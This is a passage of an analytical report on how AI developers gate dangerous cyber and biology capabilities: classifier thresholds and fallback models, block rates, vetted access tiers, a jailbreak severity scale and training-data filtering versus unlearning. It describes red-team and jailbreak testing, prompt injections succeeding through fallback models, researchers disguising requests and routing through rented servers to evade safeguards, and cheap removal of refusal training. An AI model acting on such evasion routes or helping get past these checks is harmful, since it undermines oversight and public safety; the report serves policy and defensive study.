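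The platform might still consider moving from the 1% rate to a stricter 5%. Only one malicious session a day gets through at 1%, so the change could stop at most one more a day, while blocking 39,996 more harmless sessions. That would be reasonable if the malicious session might lead to a pandemic, but a very poor trade if it might lead to a defaced website. This is some reason to set separate thresholds for biology and hacking.

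The 99% catch rate offers less protection than it suggests, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the host can close an account that keeps triggering blocks. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can notice them before anyone uses them at scale.

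### What fallback saves and what it risks

Fallback reduces c, the loss from a wrong block. Suppose a user on the invented platform loses 20 minutes finding another way to do the work after a refusal, but only four minutes if Opus gives a somewhat weaker answer instead. Refusing 9,999 harmless sessions a day then wastes about 3,333 hours, the same as sending 49,995 harmless sessions to Opus. With fallback, the platform can therefore have five times as many false positives before its users lose more time in total.

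The fallback model helps explain how Anthropic could launch with such a wide margin. It helps someone who wants a lab result explained, which an older model does well, more than it helps people with the hardest tasks, who may have chosen Fable because Opus couldn't do the work.

Fallback also reduces H, because the attacker gets an answer too. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out at the June launch that Opus 4.8 would still give users impressive hacking help, though nothing unique. Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked Fable 5.1 so consistently on hacking tests that the system performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable adds no uplift over a model that people can already use. This argument about marginal risk is sound, provided that the older model was safe enough to offer.

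The weaker model may also be easier to trick. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that a model will read and obey them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses results on this from the Fable 5.1 system card. In one test with a strong automated attacker, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback answer rather than from any of the 2,826 answers that Fable wrote itself. In a test where the models operated a computer, fallback models accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

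paddo concludes that the safeguard hands the riskiest traffic to the least robust model. The figures fit that explanation but don't quite prove it. The classifiers had already removed the most suspicious requests, so Fable may have faced an easier selection of attacks. Running the same attacks on both models would separate the two explanations. But paddo also cites Anthropic's own finding that Fable 5.1 behaves slightly worse with fallbacks than Mythos 5.1 does without them. Opus sometimes complies with a request that Mythos would have turned down, so a block can lead to an answer where no block would have led to a refusal.

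A newer fallback model might resist trickery better, but it would probably also be better at hacking. Opus 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, which is presumably one reason Anthropic still uses the older model for cybersecurity requests.

### Blocks from June to November

Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards in several steps after launch and tightened them once.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
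|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one reported technique over 99% of the time; flags more harmless coding |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

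The launch figure counts every session in which a fallback occurred, including those where the classifier was right, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over very different users. Someone who writes marketing copy may never have seen a fallback, while a virologist would have seen one for almost every professional question. On a platform with a million sessions a day, 5% would still be 50,000 sessions.

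Anthropic introduced the July classifier when Fable returned after the government order in June. The company warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more often.

The 85% reduction in August started from a very high level because Fable had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The figure covers Anthropic's products as a whole.

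According to paddo, Anthropic again gave a figure of 85% for biology with Fable 5.1. This probably counts the August improvement a second time, because the system card says the new model launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In cybersecurity, users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic also sampled security-related traffic from older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5.

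Part of the September improvement came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for flaws in source code, so a request that was correctly blocked under July's policy may now go through. This makes the service more useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking.

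Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology in early tests of Fable 5.2 in three Anthropic products. If those were the only two categories, an overall fall of 55% would mean that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, so this separation has lasted through three versions.

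Combining the reductions gives a rough estimate of how many blocks remain. Of every 100 cybersecurity blocks at launch, 40 would remain after the September change and 16 after November's. For biology, 100 would fall to 15 and then to nine. If these were the only categories and the launch rate was just under 5% of sessions, the rate would now be below 1%. The percentages come from different products and periods, some count false positives while others count all blocks, and the estimate leaves out the July increase. Even so, blocks have clearly fallen, and the wide margin at launch seems to have been largely temporary.

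### What the safeguards cost in ordinary coding

Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, comparing their scores on a general test gives an estimate of what the safeguards cost. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, with an emphasis on science and engineering, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run code faster. Anthropic reports these results:

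| Model | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, a relative drop of about 8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference is about twice what chance alone would be expected to produce. paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". In the previous versions, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, at about 45% compared with 42%.

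paddo says there is no cybersecurity in the test at all. Anthropic's description supports a weaker claim, that most of the work lies elsewhere. If the blocked tasks were of average difficulty and the fallback solved none of them, the safeguards intervened in about 8% of attempts. If it solved some, they intervened more often. That is a high rate for a test that is mostly about science and engineering. But the word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test with an older classifier, in which case customers may have lost less than the table implies.

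Despite this loss, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5, the strongest general model that Anthropic offered without Fable's restrictions. Fable 5.1 was therefore the better choice for a programmer who wanted the best average result, but the average is less helpful to someone whose project sets off the classifier every day.

Few outsiders have measured false positives directly. Shortly after the June launch, Endor Labs, a security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks with security implications. The model attempted all of them and none were blocked, so the true false positive rate for that kind of work was probably below 1.5%. This is encouraging for programmers who want to write secure code, but it is weak evidence of how often people who test other programs for weaknesses would be blocked.

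It also came before the stricter July classifier. After Fable returned that month, users complained that it had become less intelligent. BridgeBench, an outside benchmark group, reran its tests, and paddo reports that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that the model itself had not changed. The results of the two outside tests differ as one would expect if the July classifier blocked much more ordinary work, but the tests used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much more.

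Anthropic could settle the question by letting an outside group grade a random sample of blocked sessions. Counting blocks on a benchmark is a poor substitute because only the company can see what its customers ask.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Reducing false positives does little good if it also helps attackers, so how well the safeguards resist attack matters as much as the block counts. Before the June launch, outside participants in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that one outside partner tried harmful cyberattack requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with none of them.

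AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first period of testing. This suggests that testers' skill may matter more than the number of hours they spend. A thousand hours is also only about half a year's work for one person. Criminals who expect to make money from an attack have reason to spend longer, and state groups can employ specialists.

According to Anthropic, no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known as of June 30. By then, CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and the July version, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

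Three outside groups then tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers did get exploits by using a less capable model to supply the steps that turned Fable's material into an attack. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 sensitive questions, both dual-use, and produced no working exploit in 24 separate scenarios.

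The four sessions with a second model are the most informative part of these results. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable, which would mean that Fable had added little. Giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, but no access to Fable, would test this prediction. If the weaker model failed, Fable would have given real uplift through answers that its rules allow.

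In Anthropic's own test against an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Together with the outside results, this suggests that Anthropic removed many false positives in September without making the classifiers much easier to defeat. However, Anthropic published all these findings, including those of the testers it had hired. The findings also concern hacking, so they are weak evidence of how well the biology classifier would withstand the well-resourced attackers Anthropic worries about in biology.

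### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments have no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. A report that someone bypassed a model's safeguards may describe a harmless oddity or a method any criminal could use against a bank. In July, after the Amazon report led to Fable's suspension, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

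The draft scores each jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets a high score if even experts would work much faster.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
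- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets zero.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as severe as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the model has found a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

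If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The most consequential jailbreak report of the year came from Amazon's researchers, and the technique it described would probably have received this rating, if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Trajectory Labs' four exploits would probably score low as well, because each worked only on its own task and took a lot of manual effort.

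Developers also have more reason to underestimate capability gain than any other score, because a low score protects their product. The score should fall as free models improve. A jailbreak that let Fable 5 break into a weakly defended network might have scored highly in June, but by December an open-weight model could do about as well without a jailbreak. Someone therefore has to keep testing the alternatives, and an institute such as AISI would judge them more credibly than the company whose model is under review.

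Adding the scores is questionable because a technique that is public and easy to use but helps attackers little could get the same total as one that helps them a great deal but is hard to find. Multiplying would come closer to expected harm, since a very dangerous technique that nobody can obtain does no damage. But it would also give any secret technique a zero, even though the technique could leak later. The rule that reviewers can only raise a rating solves part of this problem, but it also makes the result depend more on their judgment.

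The scale is also meant to guide the response to a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For a minor jailbreak, it may be sensible to leave the classifier unchanged, because each new block on a borderline technique also stops some programmers who were only debugging.

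## Separate tiers by user, with verification and vetted programs

Since a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, a trusted access program checks the person first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programs that let approved security workers do things the public models block, and both had smaller programs for biology.

### What a check can establish

A passport and a live photograph tie an account to a real person. A business registration number shows that a company exists, and an email address at its domain suggests that the applicant works there. A certificate in penetration testing is evidence of skill. The provider can also ask how well the applicant protects the account, for example whether logging in requires more than a password.

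Purpose is much harder to check. A testing firm can supply a redacted contract to show that it had a client last spring, but nobody can document what they will want to do next year. An honest employee may later take a bribe, or change jobs and keep the login. Verification mainly makes misuse harder and riskier, because a banned user needs a new identity to come back and the police know whom to look for.

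A single account check also has to cover a great deal of activity. Ansari points out that companies renting computers to train a model are large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, whereas a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. The host can't vet each request, so it vets the account once and then relies on monitoring, which Ansari thinks intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run does.

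### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm had caused friction for people working in good faith. Individuals could reduce that friction by passing an automated identity check, and a few organizations could get more permissive models by invitation.

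In April, OpenAI added tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tier. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. Individuals can join the program by verifying their identity online, and companies can request access for a team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

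By May OpenAI had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each responds when a user asks for a working exploit for an already public flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The user wants the exploit to test whether a repair has worked.

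The default model either flagged the chat or declined to write the exploit. When it declined, it offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of React a site uses. For users with trusted access, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable server, a working exploit for it, and instructions.

The user then asked the models to test the exploit on a live website, using a harmless command that prints the name of the operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to plan checks on systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to look for vulnerable parts of the site, try the exploit and record what the compromised machines sent back. It tested the program on the practice server.

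The last request doesn't show that the user owns the website, so OpenAI relies on the earlier vetting, its terms of use and its monitoring to keep the program from being used against other people's servers. The middle tier relies on the same safeguards, because it had already supplied a working exploit that the user could run by hand against a stranger's server. The top tier mostly saves that user some work. This is probably tolerable for a flaw that had been public for five months, because attackers could find exploits elsewhere, but the same reasoning would not apply to a new flaw.

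OpenAI did not expect the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because training had mainly made it less likely to refuse requests. OpenAI therefore recommended the middle tier for most defenders and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for work that the middle tier's model might still refuse, such as penetration testing. Safeguards in the middle tier still blocked credential theft, techniques for staying hidden in a network, and attacks on third parties' systems.

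### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program began in April with one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the highest tier. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December.

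| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, with delays |
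| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | None |

The React task would fall into different tiers depending on the action and the target. Fable blocks requests to write an exploit. A Defense user should be able to confirm that the flaw affects their company's own server. A Red Team user could attack a client's website if Anthropic had also approved their firm's work for clients. Testing the system banks use to send each other money would require Specialized Access. Anthropic warns that classifiers still block some permitted work in every tier.

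Defense applicants prove who they are, describe their work and attest to basic account security. Red Team applicants must also show that attacking systems is their job. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for reporting a flaw. A company's internal testers need more, including proof of a security program and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements are fairly good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of honesty, since a skilled criminal can also get credit for reporting a flaw.

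Anthropic takes the organization's word for several controls. Red Team applicants attest that they run background checks and work on company-controlled devices, which an outsider can't easily confirm. Software enforces some of the other rules. If a company adds a 76th Red Team user in the console where it manages its access, every workspace in the organization loses access to the program until the number falls again.

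The two companies' programs differ less than their early publicity suggested, as this comparison of OpenAI's in May with Anthropic's in December shows.

| | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Individuals and organizations doing defensive work; GPT-5.5-Cyber only for selected defenders | Paying customers; individuals only in the lowest tier |
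| Checks | Identity; stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber; login that resists phishing for the most permissive models | Photo ID, plus business registration for organizations; proof of testing work for Red Team; in-depth review for Specialized |
| Permitted tasks | From reviewing code and analyzing malware up to authorized penetration testing | Similar, with a separate tier for attacks on critical systems |
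| Monitoring | Automated monitors and account-level controls; possible limits on use without stored data | Stored data and human review of flagged activity, with exemptions |
| Scale | Planned in April for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Up to 75 or 25 users per organization in the upper tiers |
| Conduct and removal | Usage policies still apply; no data theft, malware or unauthorized testing | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access for violations, including unapproved work for customers |

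Anthropic can withdraw access for a violation only if it learns of one, so removal depends largely on monitoring, which the exemptions weaken. An organization already permitted to use Fable or Mythos without data retention can use the verification program for internal work on the same terms. Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This protects confidential code and should work well against an outsider who has stolen a login, but less well if the customer's own security team is misusing the model.

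### The biology programs

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so its members get no extra access in biology. Scientists who want that access have to apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development and leaves all other safeguards on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. In November, Pogorelec described it as open to applications from organizations. Fable still blocks most biology research, so the program matters a good deal to the people it admits.

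OpenAI has a special access program for life-science research. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. Customers request an application through their OpenAI account representative, so the program is presumably hard to reach for a small laboratory without one.

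Checking a laboratory can exclude an amateur with no equipment or training. It helps much less against the well-resourced attackers Anthropic worries about in biology, because a virologist in a state weapons program may have a real doctorate, a real employer and an excellent safety record.

### A narrow product instead of the model

A provider can also let unvetted customers benefit from a restricted model without letting them give it instructions. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws. Each finding comes with a type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively do so with a model they already have access to, and a person must approve every patch.

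By November, Claude Security was using Mythos 5.2, even for companies outside the verification program. Pogorelec reports that in a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. Both models may have read about some of them in training, so the difference is more informative than either score.

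Someone who can't prompt Mythos can't ask it for an exploit or tell it to break into a network, which removes most of the danger without anyone having to judge the customer's character. But customers also can't ask whether an attacker could reach a flaw in their setup, and penetration testers can do very little of their job this way. The findings also carry some risk. Anthropic intends the tool for code the customer owns, but a dishonest customer could try it on open-source code and get a list of unpatched flaws. Fable already lets anyone search source code for flaws, so the added danger is probably modest.

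Other companies can build similar services. In a managed service, a security firm's vetted staff use the model and give the client a finished report. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, the client uses a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. By December, Anthropic was reviewing applications for both but had not yet opened the program to products that let customers prompt the model. A managed service may be more useful than direct access for a hospital with no security staff, since with direct access the hospital would still need someone to interpret the findings.

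### When vetting is worth the risk

Suppose the invented platform with a million sessions a day opens a vetted tier for security work, and 2,000 honest specialists and 50 impostors apply. Vetting passes 90% of the specialists and 5% of the impostors, so the tier serves 1,800 specialists and gives two or three impostors the model's full capability. Vetting therefore reduces the share of impostors from one in 41 applicants to about one in 720 people admitted.

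If access is worth b to each specialist, and each admitted impostor does extra damage H on average, the program is better than admitting nobody when

1,800b > 2.5H

or H < 720b. If b is $20,000 a year, the program is worth running as long as an impostor does less than $14.4 million of extra damage a year. "Extra" means beyond what the impostor could have done with the public version or a free model.

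Suppose the platform could also vet more strictly, passing 70% of specialists and 1% of impostors. Each policy is then best within a certain range of H.

| Policy | Specialists admitted | Impostors admitted, on average | Best when H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 2,000 | 50 | Under $84,000 |
| Ordinary vetting | 1,800 | 2.5 | $84,000 to $4 million |
| Strict vetting | 1,400 | 0.5 | $4 million to $56 million |
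| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | Over $56 million |

This is a good argument for several tiers, because H depends on the task. Help with analyzing malware may add very little damage, so a quick identity check is enough. Help with attacking a power grid could add a lot, so it makes sense to turn away many honest applicants to keep out one impostor. For breaking into weakly defended networks, H fell sharply once Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, so even ordinary vetting may now prevent more benefit than harm.

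In biology, the answer depends on guesses. If access gave each impostor an extra one-in-100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected harm would be ten deaths per impostor. At $10 million per life, H is $100 million, and the platform should admit nobody. But if access were worth more than about $36,000 to each scientist, strict vetting would again be the best option. A program that speeds up drug research might well be worth that much.

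The example overstates how well vetting works, partly because it assumes that each impostor applies only once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 20 of the 50 impostors would be admitted within ten attempts. Honest applicants benefit from a second chance, so linking repeated applications and checking the later ones more closely is better than banning reapplication.

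It also assumes that impostors have to apply. If thieves took over one approved account in 200 over a year, they would have nine accounts, several times as many as the impostors got by applying. Login rules may therefore prevent more misuse than closer passport checks. In June, OpenAI began requiring individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant security. Anthropic requires it for its upper tiers and extends the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, when it also stops accepting API keys there. An API key is a password that a program uses, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

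### How people get round the checks

People who want to stay anonymous can make accounts in bulk. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. Requiring a passport would make that far more expensive, but the public models don't require one.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a more worrying case. One researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through rented computers in the United States and an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found requests made through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers disguised the purpose of their work to avoid the safeguards.

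Identity checks on every user would probably have closed the first route. The second would have stayed open if Anthropic had checked only the platform, because the platform's customers were writing the requests. OpenAI had warned in April that it may know less about who is making a request and why when the request comes through another company, and that customers who use its models this way might face limits on the most permissive ones.

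Contractors create a similar gap, since a company can pass every check and then lend its access to an outside tester. Anthropic tells companies that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access, and it limits the upper tiers to the team named in the application. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. These rules make it clear who is responsible, but they still depend on the approved company not sharing its login, or on monitoring to detect work that no longer looks like that company's own.

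### Who is shut out

When OpenAI widened its program in April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview. But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the wider program, eight of them banks or investment firms.

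Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets a better model than its rivals may find more flaws and win more customers, so the choice of who gets access affects competition as well as safety. Published criteria are an improvement on lobbying. A firm rejected under Anthropic's December rules can see roughly which requirements it didn't meet, although meeting them doesn't guarantee approval.

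Independent researchers can get access, but only at the lowest level. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. This was quick, but it is one case from before the October changes. Defense Access does not cover penetration testing or exploit development, which many independent researchers do for a living.

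A self-employed tester could apply as a business instead. Without an accreditation, a CVE credit or something similar in the firm's name, the business must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, so a one-person firm can't qualify that way, however experienced its owner is. Asking for a client reference, which Anthropic already accepts as evidence, could probably catch most of the impostors this rule excludes.

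Foreign researchers face obstacles that better paperwork may not remove. In September, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an organization may not be admitted, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns about diversion are reasonable, but an honest security team can do nothing about those that arise from the country where it works.

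Both companies subsidize defenders with fewer resources. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for its models, with Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. It also gives selected open-source maintainers access to its code-scanning tool. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund has $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, starting with a few large grants. Credits help volunteers who can't afford the models, but they don't give access to researchers whose country or line of work excludes them from the higher tiers.

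## Separate tiers inside the model, with filtered data and removable parts

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one set of weights, so the public model contains every capability that Anthropic withholds from the public. Only classifiers and vetting prevent access to those capabilities. Anyone who succeeds with a jailbreak or gets approved under false pretenses can use them in full. A developer could instead give the public a model that lacks them.

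### Blocked and absent capabilities

A capability is blocked if the model has it but a safeguard keeps the user from reaching it, and absent if it isn't in the weights. Suppose someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a virus more contagious. The answer will be good if the developer only blocked virology, but poor if the model never learned it, however clever the trick. The same is true if someone steals the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the company's refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but don't change what the model knows.

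Missing knowledge also affects honest users. A student who asks how flu viruses change gets a worse answer, and the developer has to retrain the model to fix that, rather than adjust a threshold.

The student may also not notice that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained small models on text without medical content. When asked about dry lips, one model replied fluently that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Anthropic's hidden limit on AI development had the same fault, because users might not notice it.

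A developer can partly solve this by training the filtered model to refuse. When Rathi and Radford did this, their best filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. They suspect this is because a model can easily distinguish familiar text from text unlike anything in its training data.

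### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training is the shallowest method. The developer shows a finished model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it imitates the refusals. The underlying knowledge stays in the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that safety behavior learned this way can be fragile. For example, researchers removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200.

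In unlearning, the developer changes the weights of a finished model so that it handles one subject badly. In a widely used method called RMU, further training scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject and leaves them alone on other text. The model then does badly on tests of that subject, as if it had never learned it.

One way to test whether a model has lost knowledge of a subject is to retrain it on that subject and measure how quickly it relearns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) used this test on models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. After unlearning biology with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model, while a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million. This suggests that most of the biology knowledge was still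 in the model after unlearning.

Protections like these can also fail without anyone trying to remove them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations, and found that it quickly wore off when they trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text. A company that downloaded such a model and trained it on its own documents could bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident.

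These results matter less on a closed platform, where users can't retrain the model unless the host offers fine-tuning. But Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreaks and rephrased questions also recovered unlearned knowledge, and anyone with chat access can try both.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by removing the dangerous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They measured the effect with a public set of questions about dual-use biology that are harmless in themselves.

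The filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, a small language model judged whether the document was about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Neither version noticeably lowered the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

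The researchers then attacked their models by training them on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted the attack. Less than a tenth as much training had defeated safeguards added after a model's original training.

That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would stop hardly anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get, since the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, would struggle to assemble a similar dataset, though a state weapons program would not.

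Filtering failed a different test, in which the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could use it about as well as the ordinary ones. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That is a fair reply if the attacker needs a single fact, but less so if the attacker has fifty papers and can't understand them.

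Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored so little above guessing on the harmful questions that the result is a weak guide to what filtering would do to a model like Mythos.

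#### Filtering by word instead of by document

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long, useful article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep both. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, slightly worse than an ordinary model on biology, and as well as an ordinary model on other subjects.

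The effect grew with model size across their experiments, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from a handful supplied in the request.

Any filter depends on labeling an enormous amount of text correctly. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so more than half of what such a filter removes is harmless. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the same project, the researchers say they now worry more about removing too little, because losing about a tenth of the data had hardly any effect on most benchmarks. But the harmless text that a biology filter removes is presumably mostly biology, and a general benchmark could easily miss a loss of knowledge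 that a working virologist would notice.

The main drawback of filtering for separating tiers is that one training run produces one model with one set of capabilities. A developer that wants a public version without virology and a laboratory version with it needs two models. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy the missing material for trusted users, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues mention a simpler option, in which the host gives trusted users' sessions access to a database of the missing knowledge. This could work because a filtered model can use what it reads, as the failed test showed. Neither team built such a service.

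### GRAM

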